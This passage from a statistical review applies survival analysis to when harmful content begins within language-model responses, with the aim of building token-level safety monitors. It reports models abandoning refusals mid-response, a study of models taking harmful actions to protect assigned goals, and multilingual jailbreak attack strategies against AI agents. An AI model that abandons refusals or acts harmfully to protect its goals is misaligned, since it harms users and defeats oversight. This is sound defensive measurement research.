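Even a near-certain refusal at the first token gave little protection. An analyst who stopped tracking each response at the refusal would have recorded these 83 harmful responses as safe. The result shows that a model can refuse and then produce harmful content. It is weak evidence of how often this happens in an ordinary chatbot, because it comes from one model that the researchers had deliberately trained on harmful data.

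A refusal was much less likely to be reversed in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026). The researchers inserted a token that committed a model either to a harmful action or to refusing it, then let the model act through one of two tools. The model took the harmful action about 98 percent of the time after the harmful token and about 3 percent after the refusal token. This test allowed only one action after the choice, whereas a long written answer gives a model many more chances to abandon a refusal.

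Tian and colleagues also tested a defense that keeps the fine-tuned model's first-token probabilities close to the original model's and trains the fine-tuned model on complete refusals. Doing both worked better than doing either alone in all 15 model-benchmark pairs. This suggests that starting a refusal and sustaining it are partly separate, so a survival model should give each its own hazard.

### Refusal as a state that a response can leave

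A multi-state model can do this. *Reflection on modern methods* (2021) compares competing-risks models with the illness–death model, in which a healthy person can die directly or fall ill first. Here refusal takes the place of illness, and recovery is possible. A response is either neutral or refusing while it runs, and it leaves the at-risk set when harm begins or it ends safely. These are hypothetical probabilities for each block of 100 tokens:

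| State at the start of the block | Neutral at the end | Refusing at the end | Harm begins | Ends safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 10% | 5% | 35% |
| Refusing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |

In this example, the hazard of harm is higher for responses that contain a refusal. This can happen even if refusing makes every response safer, because models refuse mainly when the request is dangerous.

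Suppose 800 responses start neutral and 200 start with a refusal. In the first block, harm begins in 40 of the neutral responses and 20 of the refusing ones. At the start of the second block, 420 responses are neutral and 100 are refusing. Harm begins in 21 of those neutral responses and 10 of the refusing ones. By token 200, harm has begun in 91 of the 1,000 responses, or 9.1 percent. An analyst who treated every refusal as final would count only 60 and report 6 percent.

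The table assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. Refusals are probably most likely to give way to harmful content in their first sentence, so a better model would let the hazard of harm depend on how many tokens ago the refusal began. Fitting either model requires labels for where each refusal starts and stops, which the "mixed" label in HaloGuard doesn't provide.

A more direct test uses rollouts: a researcher takes responses in which the model has just refused, samples many continuations from that point and counts how many turn harmful. If refusal were a competing event, none of them would. The researcher can also insert the refusal, as in the experiment with the two tools, to get data on prompts that the model rarely refuses, although a model may abandon an inserted refusal more readily than one it wrote itself.

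### Correct and incorrect answers as rival endings

There appears to be no published competing-risks model of when harm begins within a response. The closest application that measures time in tokens is Jiang and colleagues' study of mathematics answers, which treats correct and incorrect completion as competing events. Their method, CRATER, predicts the probability that a response will have finished correctly, finished incorrectly or still be running at any token up to the cap of 4,096.

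They collected ten responses from each of ten models to 2,787 competition problems, 278,700 responses in all, of which 3.4 percent hit the cap. They fitted the model to 1,400 problems and tested it on the rest. For model m and ending k, the hazard is

h_k(s) = exp(xβ_k + c log s + α_km(s))

Here s is the position as a fraction of the cap. The features x are ten numbers that summarize the problem's text, chosen to separate problems by subject and difficulty. The term c log s is a time trend shared by all models, and α is a line with up to 18 bends that lets each model and ending depart from that trend. A penalty on the bends keeps the line from fitting noise. For each finished response, the fit uses the hazard of its own ending and the probability of running that long, while for a capped response it uses only the probability of reaching the cap.

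The hazard of a correct answer rose early and then fell for all ten models. For five of them, the hazard of an incorrect answer eventually overtook it, so a response still running late on was more likely to finish wrong than right. Easy problems finish early, and the responses still running are mostly to hard ones, so, as with harm, this pattern doesn't prove that long reasoning causes errors.

The coefficients also show why both hazards matter. A one-standard-deviation change in the feature that best separates problems by difficulty cut the hazard of a correct answer by 49 percent and that of an incorrect answer by only 7 percent. The harder problems still produce more wrong answers because fewer responses reach a correct answer first. If the hazard of a correct answer were initially nine times that of a wrong one, and both hazards were constant, this change would raise the eventual share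 of wrong answers from 10 to about 17 percent. A request that delays safe endings could raise the incidence of harm in the same way.

Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy by the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes over all token positions, so lower scores are better.

| Version of the model | Error on new problems |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0910 |
| Hazards constant over tokens | 0.0939 |
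| No information about the problem | 0.0973 |
| Neither | 0.0996 |

Letting the hazard vary over tokens reduced the error by 3 percent, about half the reduction from using information about the problem. It helped more in predicting whether at least one of several attempts would succeed within a given token cap. After a calibration step that allowed for remaining differences between problems, the average error was 0.9 percentage points with time-varying hazards and 6.4 points with constant ones. For ten attempts of 512 tokens each, the model predicted a 90 percent chance of at least one correct answer before calibration and 52 percent after it, while the observed rate was 51 percent.

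The main result is for routing, which means choosing a model and a token cap for each problem before generation starts. CRATER estimates the chance of a correct answer and the expected number of tokens for each of 80 combinations of model and cap. The best version lowered the average cost by 53.39 percent compared with always using the strongest model at the full cap, while accuracy fell from 97.30 to 96.42 percent.

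Much of that saving doesn't depend on survival analysis. A simpler router that looked up similar training problems saved 43.95 percent, and one that made no use of the problem saved 20.38 percent. The prices were hypothetical, and most of CRATER's choices kept the full cap, so the savings are weak evidence of the value of knowing when a response will finish.

### What changes when the event is harm

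A mathematics answer ends at a known token, and software can check whether it is correct. The onset of harmful content is harder to locate, and the response usually continues after it. The end of such a response should not count as a safe ending, but an analyst who took ending times directly from a service's logs would count it as one.

Harm is also much rarer than a wrong answer. Anthropic's newer classifier system would have refused 0.05 percent of traffic. If the same share of responses turned harmful, a dataset as large as CRATER's would contain only about 139 onsets, too few to estimate a flexible curve for each of ten models. CRATER also uses only the problem's text, which is enough to choose a model or a cap in advance but not to decide when to stop a response. A live monitor would need hazards that change with the text generated so far.

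TRACE, by Garg and colleagues, estimates a cause-specific hazard but models harm as the only event. In training, it treats a safe response as having no harm up to its last token, which is a sound way to learn that hazard. TRACE's running risk also makes sense for a response that has already reached token 300. However, projecting the risk forward from token 100 to token 300 would overstate the chance of harm, because many responses end in between. Including the language model's probability of ending the response at each token would correct this.

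A lack of suitable records may be a larger obstacle than a lack of methods. Bouke checked 102 safety evaluations of AI agents and found that 87 recorded harmful or rule-breaking outcomes, but only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome and only 20 did both. Seventy-nine counted running out of budget as failure, and none reported everything needed to estimate the competing hazards. For text, a usable record would give the position of the first harmful passage, the start and end of any refusal, the last token, and whether the model, the length cap or a monitor ended the response.

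## Can a Cox model describe risk across a response?

A Cox model estimates how much a feature of a response, such as the language of the request, raises or lowers the hazard. It suits comparisons between prompts, models or languages after the responses are complete, but it is poorly suited to forecasting harm token by token. Nobody appears to have published a Cox model of when harm begins within a response, so the evidence comes from statistical theory and from studies that measure time in turns or attack attempts.

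### A shared curve and a multiplier

The statistician David Cox introduced the model in 1972. Cho, Hong and Du (2025), in *An Accurate Computational Approach for Partial Likelihood Using Poisson-Binomial Distributions*, describe it as arguably the most widely used method for survival data with covariates, which are features recorded for each case. The model is

h(t given x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, the hazard at token t for a response whose features are all zero, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. Suppose x is 1 for requests about weapons and 0 for all others, and the hazard ratio is 2. If the baseline hazard is 1 in 2,000 at token 50 and 1 in 750 at token 250, responses to weapons requests have hazards of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 375 at those tokens. The baseline can have any shape, but the model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio is the same at every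 token.

Three responses are enough to show how the model estimates the ratio.

| Response | Request | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | Harm began at token 40 |
| B | About weapons | Harm began at token 120 |
| C | Ordinary | Still harmless at the cap of 300 tokens |

Write r for the hazard ratio. At token 40, all three responses are at risk and one turns harmful. The chance that it is A equals A's hazard divided by the sum of the three hazards:

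h₀(40) / (h₀(40) + r × h₀(40) + h₀(40)) = 1 / (2 + r)

The baseline cancels. At token 120, only B and C are at risk, and the chance that B is the one to turn harmful is r / (1 + r). The product of these two fractions is the partial likelihood, and the estimate of r is the value that makes it largest, which here is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. With only three responses, this estimate is very uncertain. The partial likelihood is 0.172 at the estimate and 0.167 at r = 1, where weapons requests make no difference.

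Only the order of the onsets affects the estimate. If A had turned harmful at token 2 and B at token 299, r would still be 1.41. An analyst can therefore compare two kinds of request without knowing how the hazard rises and falls along a response. To turn the ratio into a probability of harm, the analyst must then estimate the baseline.

### Many onsets at the same token

The calculation assumes that no two responses turn harmful at the same token, but token positions are whole numbers, so ties are common. Almost all the onsets in the first HaloGuard corpus, by Lenin and colleagues, tie at the first token, whereas the responses that Li, Wu and colleagues studied would have few ties at that position. Labels that identify only the sentence or block where harm begins create ties throughout the response.

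Breheny explains in University of Iowa lecture notes that ties usually arise because studies record times only to the nearest day. The most natural solution is to treat every order of the tied events as equally likely and average over them. This is slow when many events tie, so software offers two shortcuts. Breslow's method keeps all the tied responses in the at-risk set for each of their onsets, while Efron's removes them gradually. According to the thesis *Handling Tied Events in Cox Proportional Hazard Regression Modeling*, Breslow's method works well when ties are not too common, and Efron's is almost always close to the exact answer.

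The choice can change the result considerably. Suppose 25 of 50 responses to dangerous requests and 5 of 50 responses to ordinary requests turn harmful at the first token, and no others turn harmful later.

| Method | Estimated ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Breslow | 5 | Probabilities of 50 and 10 percent |
| Efron | About 6.5 | Hazards in continuous time, before rounding |
| Cox's discrete method | About 9 | Odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 9 |

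All three ratios are reasonable answers to slightly different questions. Tan (2020), in *Consistent and robust inference in hazard probability and odds models*, shows that Breslow's method correctly estimates a ratio of probabilities, although statisticians had regarded it as an approximation to the method based on odds. When the hazards are as small as 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000, all three ratios are almost exactly 5.

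Averaging over orders makes sense for sentence labels, because two onsets in the same numbered sentence usually fall at different tokens. But when two responses turn harmful at token 1, there is no finer order to recover. Cox's discrete method fits that case better, but Tan notes that exact calculation becomes intractable with many ties. For example, if 30 of 100 responses turn harmful at the same token, there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose which 30. Cho and colleagues use a Fourier transform to avoid listing them all. In their simulations, this gave less biased estimates than Breslow's or Efron's method when there were many ties, although their theory also assumes that ties come from rounding.

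A simpler fix is to model harm at the first token separately, then start the Cox model at the second token. In the first HaloGuard corpus, that would leave 3,122 onsets to inform the timing estimates. Another option is a discrete-time model, in which ties are expected.

### When the hazard ratio fades

A dangerous topic might raise the hazard sharply at the start of a response and hardly at all later, which would violate the proportional hazards assumption. The table below covers 500 responses on a dangerous topic and 500 on other topics, assuming that none ends before the cap. The last column gives the single hazard ratio that a Cox model with Breslow's method would estimate if the cap fell at the end of that row's block.

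| Tokens | Hazard, dangerous topic | Hazard, other topics | True ratio | Cox estimate with cap here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 16% | 2% | 8 | 8 |
| 101–200 | 4% | 2% | 2 | 5.1 |
| 201–300 | 2% | 2% | 1 | 3.8 |

With a cap of 300 tokens, the Cox model gives a hazard ratio of 3.8, but no block has that ratio. The estimate depends on the cap, so two teams using different caps on the same language model could publish ratios of 8 and 3.8 without either making an arithmetic mistake. Even if the ratio is constant for every individual response, the ratio across all responses can fall at later tokens when prompts differ in risk, because the riskiest responses tend to become harmful first and leave the analysis.

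The usual check uses Schoenfeld residuals. The residual at each onset is the feature value of the response that turned harmful minus the average value in the at-risk set, weighted by each response's estimated hazard. In the three-response example, the residual is 0 − 0.41 = −0.41 at token 40 and 1 − 0.59 = 0.41 at token 120. If residuals from many onsets rise or fall with token position, the hazard ratio is changing. A test on a very large dataset will detect changes too small to matter, and a test on a few dozen onsets can miss a ratio that falls from 8 to 1, so the size of the change is worth estimating too.

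The model can instead estimate a separate ratio for each stretch of text, which would recover the 8, 2 and 1 in the table. It can also let the ratio change smoothly with token position, for example as a linear function of the position's logarithm. Both approaches need enough onsets late in the response, where they may be scarce.

A third repair, stratification, gives each group its own baseline hazard and compares responses only within groups. If the hazard curves of two language models have different shapes, stratifying by language model removes the need for a constant ratio between them. However, the analysis no longer produces a hazard ratio for the stratifying feature, so this repair doesn't help someone whose main question is which model is riskier.

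### Features that the response itself produces

The request, the language model and its sampling settings are fixed before the response begins, but the model's hidden state changes at every token and exists only while the response is being written. Statisticians call such a feature an internal covariate. A Cox model can use one by replacing x with x(t), the covariate's value at token t. TRACE, by Garg and colleagues, also relies on the language model's activations at each token, although it is not a Cox model.

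An internal covariate gives the hazard at the current token but not a survival curve for the tokens ahead, because their hazards depend on hidden states that don't exist yet. Suppose the state at token 200 implies a hazard of 0.1 percent per token. If the state never changed, the chance of harm in the next 100 tokens would be 9.5 percent. But if half of the possible continuations soon settle into a state with a hazard of 0.01 percent and the other half into one with a hazard of 1 percent, the chance of harm is about 1 percent in the first half and 63 percent in the second, or 32 percent overall.

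A forecast therefore has to average over possible continuations, as the risk score of Kavumba and colleagues does. But someone who has sampled enough continuations can make that forecast without a Cox model, by counting how many turn harmful.

Adjusting for internal covariates can also distort comparisons. If requests in one language are riskier because they put the model in a more compliant hidden state, adjusting for that state may push the hazard ratio for language close to 1. An analyst who wants to estimate the full effect of language should not adjust for the hidden state.

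### Languages compared over attack strategies

*Helpful to a Fault* makes the best published use of a Cox model on AI misuse. It tested AI agents on 176 prompts built from 44 harmful intents, with up to ten attack strategies per prompt. Time is measured as the number of strategies tried until one succeeds, and prompts for which all ten failed are censored. The Cox model compares six languages with English and is stratified by intent, so an easy intent in Urdu isn't compared with a hard one in English.

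Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded sooner in French (95 percent interval for the hazard ratio, 1.04–1.64), Ukrainian (1.11–1.79) and Urdu (1.18–2.08) than in English. Attacks on Qwen3-Next succeeded later in Hindi (0.62–0.98) and Telugu (0.44–0.74) than in English. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, whereas about one would do so by chance if language had no effect.

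The Telugu result also shows why hazard ratios need careful interpretation. The midpoint of the interval for the Telugu hazard ratio is about 0.57. Attacks on Qwen3-Next eventually succeeded for 85 percent of English prompts, so if that ratio applied to the pooled prompts, the Telugu rate would be about 66 percent. The actual rate was 80 percent. Part of this gap is expected, because the ratio applies within each intent, and pooling intents of different difficulty moves the ratio toward 1. The gap could also mean that Telugu attacks succeed more slowly at first and then catch up, which would violate the proportional hazards assumption.

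The low ratio also doesn't show that Qwen3-Next is safer in Telugu. Its score for how much of the harmful task it carried out was slightly higher in Telugu than in English (74.1 against 72.6). According to the researchers, the agent often used its tools imperfectly, so it earned a high score but its output didn't fulfill the intent and didn't count as an event. A study of token onsets would have the same difficulty if a model gave harmful but incorrect instructions.

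### Turns in a conversation

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li et al., ICLR 2026) compares Cox models with two alternatives. The data cover 36,951 turns, and the event is the first wrong answer. The main features measure drift, meaning how far the wording of the conversation moves. Prompt-to-prompt drift is the distance between consecutive user messages, and cumulative drift is the sum of those distances so far.

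The first alternative was an accelerated failure time model, in which features stretch or shrink the time until the event instead of multiplying the hazard. A factor of 0.5 would move a typical failure from turn 6 to turn 3. The second was a random survival forest, which builds hundreds of decision trees on random samples of the data. Each tree sorts cases into groups with different survival and estimates a cumulative hazard for each group. The forest then averages these estimates. The forest can capture complicated combinations of features without assuming proportional hazards.

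| Model | Ranking accuracy (0.5 is chance) | Average probability error |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox with interactions | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Weibull accelerated failure time | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| Same, with interactions | 0.869 | 0.175 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

The interactions let the effect of drift differ between language models. All five methods ranked conversations well by how soon they would fail, but the Cox models' probabilities were poor. Their squared error reached 0.446 by the eighth turn, whereas predicting 50 percent for every conversation would give 0.25.

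Prompt-to-prompt drift had the largest effect, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Drift is one minus the cosine similarity of two messages, so it is 0 for messages with identical meaning and 1 for unrelated ones. If the ratio is for a full unit of drift, a difference of 0.2 would raise the hazard by only about 36 percent. The effect also changed over the conversation according to the Schoenfeld test (p = 0.032), so 4.7 is at best an average.

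Li and colleagues attribute the Cox models' poor probabilities to such violations of proportional hazards. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Weibull model also implies proportional hazards. Its hazard is

h(t) = k × t^(k−1) / λ^k

Features change only λ, so the ratio between two conversations is the same at every turn. A more likely cause is that the methods used different information. The Cox models used the drift at each turn, while the accelerated failure time models used one summary of the whole conversation, which may contain information about how long it lasted. One accelerated failure time model had an error of 0.000 at the eighth turn, which is implausibly low for a real forecast.

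The same problem weakens the study's most surprising claim, that cumulative drift protects against failure. Cumulative drift can only grow, so if it is measured only up to the failure, longer conversations will tend to have more of it even if it has no protective effect. The Cox models are less vulnerable to this problem because they compare conversations at the same turn, and they also gave hazard ratios below 1. But the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift failed sooner, after a median of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 in the low-risk group.

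Accelerated failure time models, in their standard form, also assume that every response eventually turns harmful, but most never do. They treat each covariate as multiplying the time to onset, whereas a disclaimer at the start of a response delays harm by a roughly fixed number of tokens. Random survival forests avoid both assumptions, but they need many responses that turn harmful and don't produce a single ratio that is easy to report.

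### Repeated attempts without a Cox model

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, sent each of 60 harmful prompts to three small models up to ten times, stopping at the first harmful answer. Topol estimated survival curves and tested whether they differed, but left regression models for later work, so the paper reports no hazard ratios. Phi-3 Mini gave a harmful answer to 52 percent of the prompts, Llama 3.2 to 10 percent and Qwen 3 to 7 percent. Phi-3 Mini differed clearly from the other two, which didn't differ clearly from each other.

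The survival figures allow a rough estimate of the missing hazard ratio. If hazards are proportional, dividing one model's log survival by another's should give about the same number at every attempt. Dividing Phi-3 Mini's by Llama 3.2's gives about 6.5 after five attempts and 6.9 after ten. These values are consistent with a constant ratio near 7, but Llama 3.2 had only six events, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

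Topol interprets the higher hazard in Phi-3 Mini's early attempts as a window in which its safeguards weaken. This is unlikely, because every attempt started a new conversation and nothing carried over from earlier ones. Mixing easy and hard prompts is enough to make the hazard fall. The reported median times are also misleading. Llama 3.2 has a median of two attempts even though 90 percent of its prompts survived all ten, so the median seems to cover only the prompts that succeeded.

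Errors by the judge model also build up over repeated attempts. The judge disagreed with human labels in 17.1 percent of 749 test cases. If it wrongly labeled 1 percent of safe answers as harmful, ten attempts would produce a false event for 9.6 percent of prompts, which is close to Llama 3.2's total percentage.

### Comparing models on the token clock

CRATER, the model of mathematics answers, resembles a Cox model stratified by language model, but Jiang and colleagues estimate the baseline along with the ratios instead of canceling it. They measure uncertainty by resampling whole problems, each with its 100 responses. A study of harm should likewise resample prompts, because 100 responses to one prompt provide much less information than responses to 100 prompts.

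A company could give two versions of a chatbot the same prompts and compare them with a Cox model stratified by prompt. It would analyze the first token separately, remove responses from the at-risk set when they end safely, and estimate one hazard ratio for early text and another for later text. Precision depends mainly on the number of onsets. With 139 onsets divided evenly between the versions, the 95 percent interval would run from roughly 0.72 to 1.4 times the estimate, even before allowing for repeated prompts. As with any comparison of hazards, the company should also compare the cumulative incidence of harm.

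A live monitor needs the hazard itself, because a hazard ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000 or from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10. Calculating the hazard requires the baseline, which may not carry over to new data even if the ratio does. The risk after the first token differs about 37-fold between the two HaloGuard corpora, so a monitor that took its baseline from one and ran on the other could rank responses correctly and still stop far too many or far too few of them.

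## How are discrete-time hazards learned from tokens and hidden states?

A discrete-time hazard model estimates the hazard at every token, including the baseline that a Cox model leaves out. Fitting one means training a binary classifier on a dataset with one row for each token that a response reaches while still harmless. The classifier predicts whether harm begins at that token. This works well if the training data show where harm begins. With only response-level labels, the model can learn how much risk a response carries, but it has to use patterns across responses to infer where harm begins.

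### One row for every token at risk

The rearrangement comes from the social sciences, where Paul Allison described it in 1982. Williams (2018), in *Panel Data and Multilevel Models for Categorical Outcomes*, illustrates it with Allison's data on 301 male and 177 female biochemists. The event is promotion to associate professor. Each scientist has one record for every year as an assistant professor, labeled 0 until the promotion and 1 in the year it happens, with no records afterward. This gives 1,741 records for the men and 1,056 for the women. Features such as the number of published articles can change between records.

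Ordinary logistic regression needs no correction for having several records from one person. As Allison explains in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, the likelihood splits into factors so that the records are effectively independent. For language models, this result covers the tokens within one response, but not several responses to the same prompt, which may share a risk that the features miss. Singer and Willett (1993), in *It's About Time*, showed education researchers how to fit discrete-time hazard models with standard software, using the careers of 3,941 special educators.

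With one row per 100-token block, the life table for 1,000 responses becomes 1,000 + 600 + 300 = 1,900 rows, of which 100 have the label 1. A logistic regression with a separate intercept for each block reproduces the table's hazards of 4, 5 and 10 percent. With one row per token, the same responses produce about 147,500 rows and still only 100 onsets.

Grouping tokens into blocks hides how long each response was at risk. For example, a response that ended safely at token 10 counts as a full row in the first block. *A Scalable Discrete-Time Survival Model for Neural Networks* (2018) counts a censored case as having survived an interval only if it got past the midpoint. If half of the 360 safe endings in the first block came before the midpoint, this rule would remove 180 rows and raise the hazard from 4 to 4.9 percent. Accumulating the token hazards over the block also gives 4.9 percent,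 which is the risk for a response that runs the full 100 tokens. The 4 percent figure is the share of responses that turn harmful when some end early.

### What each response contributes to the likelihood

Fitting the model means maximizing the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the observed data. Suppose a response has three tokens with hazards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Its contribution to the likelihood depends on the information in its label.

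| What the label shows | Contribution | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| No harm through the last token, n | (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(n)) | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 |
| Harm begins at token t | (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1)) × h(t) | For token 2: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Harm begins at an unknown token | 1 − (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(n)) | 1 − 0.504 = 0.496 |

Software works with the log-likelihood, which turns the products into sums. A safe response contributes the sum of log(1 − h) over its tokens. A harmful response with a known onset contributes the same sum up to the token before the onset, plus log h at the onset, and nothing for later tokens. A harmful response with an unknown onset contributes log(1 − product of (1 − h)), where the product is over all its tokens.

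Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks*, show that a familiar loss covers both safe responses and known onsets. Let y be 0 at every at-risk token before the onset and 1 at the onset itself. The negative log-likelihood is then

loss = −sum over at-risk tokens of [y × log h + (1 − y) × log(1 − h)]

The negative log-likelihood of a discrete-time hazard model is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classifiers. Kvamme and Borgan credit Brown with discovering this in 1975. A team that already trains a per-token classifier on onset labels could turn it into a hazard model by deleting every training row after the onset.

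When the onset is unknown, cross-entropy can still be used with one label for the whole response. If R is the cumulative risk at the last token, the loss is −log R for a harmful response and −log(1 − R) for a safe one. TRACE, by Garg and colleagues, trains its token hazards with this loss.

A sentence label narrows the onset to a range of tokens without identifying the exact one. If the label places the onset at token 2 or 3 of the example, it contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.396 to the likelihood, which is the chance of reaching token 2 safely times the chance that harm then begins at token 2 or 3. Because each kind of label has its own term, a developer can combine a few thousand expensive onset labels with a much larger set of cheap response-level ones.

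*Deep Recurrent Survival Analysis* (Ren, Qin and colleagues, 2018) uses all three terms from the table but applies two of them to the same cases. When the time of an event is known, the loss rewards the model for predicting that time and again for predicting that the event happened by the end of observation. The exact time already implies the second fact, so the combined loss is no longer a likelihood. If each response had only one token and 100 of 1,000 were harmful, giving both terms full weight would raise the fitted risk from 10 to 18 percent.

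### What response-level labels leave open

A three-token response has a total risk of 0.5 if its hazards are (0.5, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0.5), or about 0.206 at every token. These hazards place the risk at the start, at the end, and throughout the response, respectively. The response-level loss is the same for all three, so training on that response alone cannot determine which is right.

Comparing responses that share an opening can help locate where harm begins. Suppose a harmful response consists of a shared opening A followed by B, and a safe one consists of A followed by C. Any hazard at A makes the safe response less likely, so the best fit puts no risk at A or C and all of it at B. Sampling several continuations of the same prefix produces such comparisons. If one of the full responses is harmless throughout, the shared prefix contains no onset, so harm in the others must begin after it. A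 mistaken safe label would invalidate this inference, so it is sensible to check the safe response carefully.

Patterns across responses can also lead the model to learn the wrong timing. If most harmful responses follow dangerous requests, and the hidden state at the first token reveals the request, the model can put nearly all the risk at the first token and still predict the labels well. The response-level loss doesn't penalize this prompt shortcut.

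The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from audio. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, trained speech recognizers on 206 hours of recordings, with labels for which speech sounds occurred in each recording but not when. One system combined its scores for short slices of audio with the "noisy-or" formula, 1 − product of (1 − score), which is also the formula for cumulative risk. Another used the highest score. The phone error rate was 91.5 percent with noisy-or and 40.7 percent with the maximum.

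The noisy-or system could satisfy the label without finding the sound. In one recording, it gave a sound a score of about 0.02 in each of 130 slices, which adds up to a total of 0.93. The mathematics of training explains why such a solution persists. For a harmful response, the loss raises each token's score, before its conversion to a probability, with a force proportional to

h(t) × (1 − R) / R

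With a hazard of 0.02 at all 130 tokens, the gradient on each token's hazard logit is 0.0016. If the label gave the onset, the gradient at that token would be 1 − h, or 0.98, roughly 600 times larger. Without an onset label, the gradient is also largest at the token with the highest hazard, so training can reinforce an accidental early guess about the position.

Wang, Li and Metze also blame the formula's assumption that the slices are independent. That criticism doesn't apply to hazards, because each hazard is conditional on no earlier onset, and multiplying conditional probabilities doesn't require independence. But a hazard model could still have the other problem they found, which is that a system can predict well whether something occurs and still locate it poorly. In a second experiment, on traffic and warning sounds, the two systems were almost equally good at identifying which sounds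 a recording contained, with F1 scores of 49.6 and 50.1. The noisy-or system was worse at locating them, with an error rate of 83.5 percent against 75.7, even when the team tuned both systems' thresholds on the test recordings.

In *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018), the same team compared five ways to combine the scores. They preferred linear softmax, which divides the sum of the squared scores by the sum of the scores. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.75. In a positive recording, training raises the scores that are above half this value and lowers the others, so the scores move toward 0 and 1. On the traffic sounds, linear softmax located events with an F1 of 43.7, compared with 35.4 for the maximum, which missed far more of them.

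Linear softmax scores are not hazards, and combining them does not give a cumulative risk, but they could help propose onsets for people or a judge model to check. A hazard model could then learn from the confirmed positions. Even a few hundred confirmed onsets would also show whether a model trained on response-level labels assigns high risk near where the harmful content begins.

### Forecasts and judgments

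A hazard at token t is a forecast if the monitor estimates it before reading that token and a judgment if it does so afterward. Suppose a response is harmless so far, and the language model gives a 20 percent chance that the next token will complete a dangerous instruction. Before the model picks a token, the correct hazard is 0.2. Afterward, a monitor that reads the token should give a hazard close to 1 if it was the dangerous one and close to 0 otherwise. These judgments average 0.2, so both the forecast and the judgments can be perfectly calibrated.

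In training, the difference between forecasting and judging is a one-position shift in the labels. The language model chooses token t using the hidden state after token t − 1, so pairing that state with the label for token t trains a forecast. Pairing the state after token t with the same label trains a judgment instead. *AERIC* uses the state before the token, whereas TRACE uses the state of the token itself and so mostly judges text that already exists.

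The judgment will nearly always look more accurate than the forecast because its input includes the token being judged. In the example, the best possible forecast has an average cross-entropy of 0.50, while a perfect judgment has a cross-entropy of 0. Comparing two hazard models is therefore fair only if both read the same text. A judgment can still protect the user if the service holds back each token until the monitor has read it, but a judgment can't warn that the next token is likely to be harmful.

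One token gives very little warning, so some monitors forecast further ahead. *AERIC* covers a short horizon, and ForeSight, by Wang, Wei and colleagues, covers the whole response. A longer horizon also gives the model more positive examples. With a horizon of 20 tokens, each onset in the life table would supply up to 20 positive rows instead of one, raising their share from about 1 in 1,475 to roughly 1 in 74. However, these rows describe the same 100 onsets and overlap heavily, so treating them as independent makes the results look far more certain than they are. The label can also be missing near a token cap. If a response is still harmless when it reaches a cap of 300, the label at token 290 is unknown, because harm might have begun between tokens 301 and 310.

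### Position, prompt and hidden state

A simple model adds up the evidence from each source on the log-odds scale:

log(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = a(t) + b × x + c × z(t)

Here a(t) describes how the hazard depends on position, x contains features of the prompt, and z(t) contains the hidden state available at token t. The coefficients b and c determine how strongly each feature affects the hazard.

Besides logistic regression, the manual for the statistics software Stata describes the complementary log-log model, which replaces the left side of the regression equation with log(−log(1 − h(t))) and is the discrete-time version of proportional hazards. The two models are almost identical when hazards are small but differ where onsets are common, as at the first token in some datasets. If the hazard there is 30 percent, a coefficient that doubles the odds raises it to 46 percent, while one that doubles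 the underlying continuous-time hazard raises it to 51 percent. The manual also covers models with frailty, which could represent unmeasured differences between prompts.

A separate a(t) for each of 2,000 positions would need far more onsets than most datasets contain. CRATER, by Jiang and colleagues, avoids this with its penalized line, which has more of its possible bends near the start. That approach also suits harm, but CRATER's shared time trend makes the hazard approach zero at the start of the response. This is reasonable for finishing a mathematics problem but would be badly wrong for harm that begins at the first token, so a model of harm should give that token its own intercept.

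Hidden states contain more information than the other features, but they are also the easiest to overfit. In a typical 8-billion-parameter model, the state at each layer has 4,096 numbers, so a linear model could easily separate 100 onsets from the other rows by chance. *AERIC* therefore compresses each state to 128 numbers and trains only 387 parameters.

Compression doesn't prevent overfitting if it is learned from the same training data. Jiang and colleagues used their training problems to choose the ten numbers that summarize each problem's text. CRATER's prediction error was 0.074 on the training problems and 0.091 on new ones, a rise of 23 percent. Without information about the problem, the error rose by only 7 percent. Most of the gap probably comes from overfitting, though the new problems may also have been slightly harder. Jiang and colleagues could detect the overfitting because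 they kept all responses to a problem together, in either the training or the test data. A random split by token would put neighboring tokens of the same response in both, which would make almost any monitor look good.

Neural networks can replace the weighted sums with more flexible functions while keeping the same likelihood. *Neural networks to predict survival from RNA-seq data in oncology* (2021) describes a 1998 network by Biganzoli and colleagues that takes one row per person and interval and outputs a hazard. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) calls the general practice of fitting hazards with classifiers "survival stacking".

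Many of these networks forecast the whole hazard curve from information available at the start. Even Ren and colleagues' recurrent network receives the same features at every step, along with the time. A streaming monitor gets new evidence with each token, so its hazard at token 200 can use everything written by then. This favors predicting hazards over predicting the onset distribution directly, which would require dividing the total probability among all future tokens before the model writes them. Predicting hazards also performed slightly better in Kvamme and Borgan's experiments, which used only starting information.

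### Rare onsets and class weights

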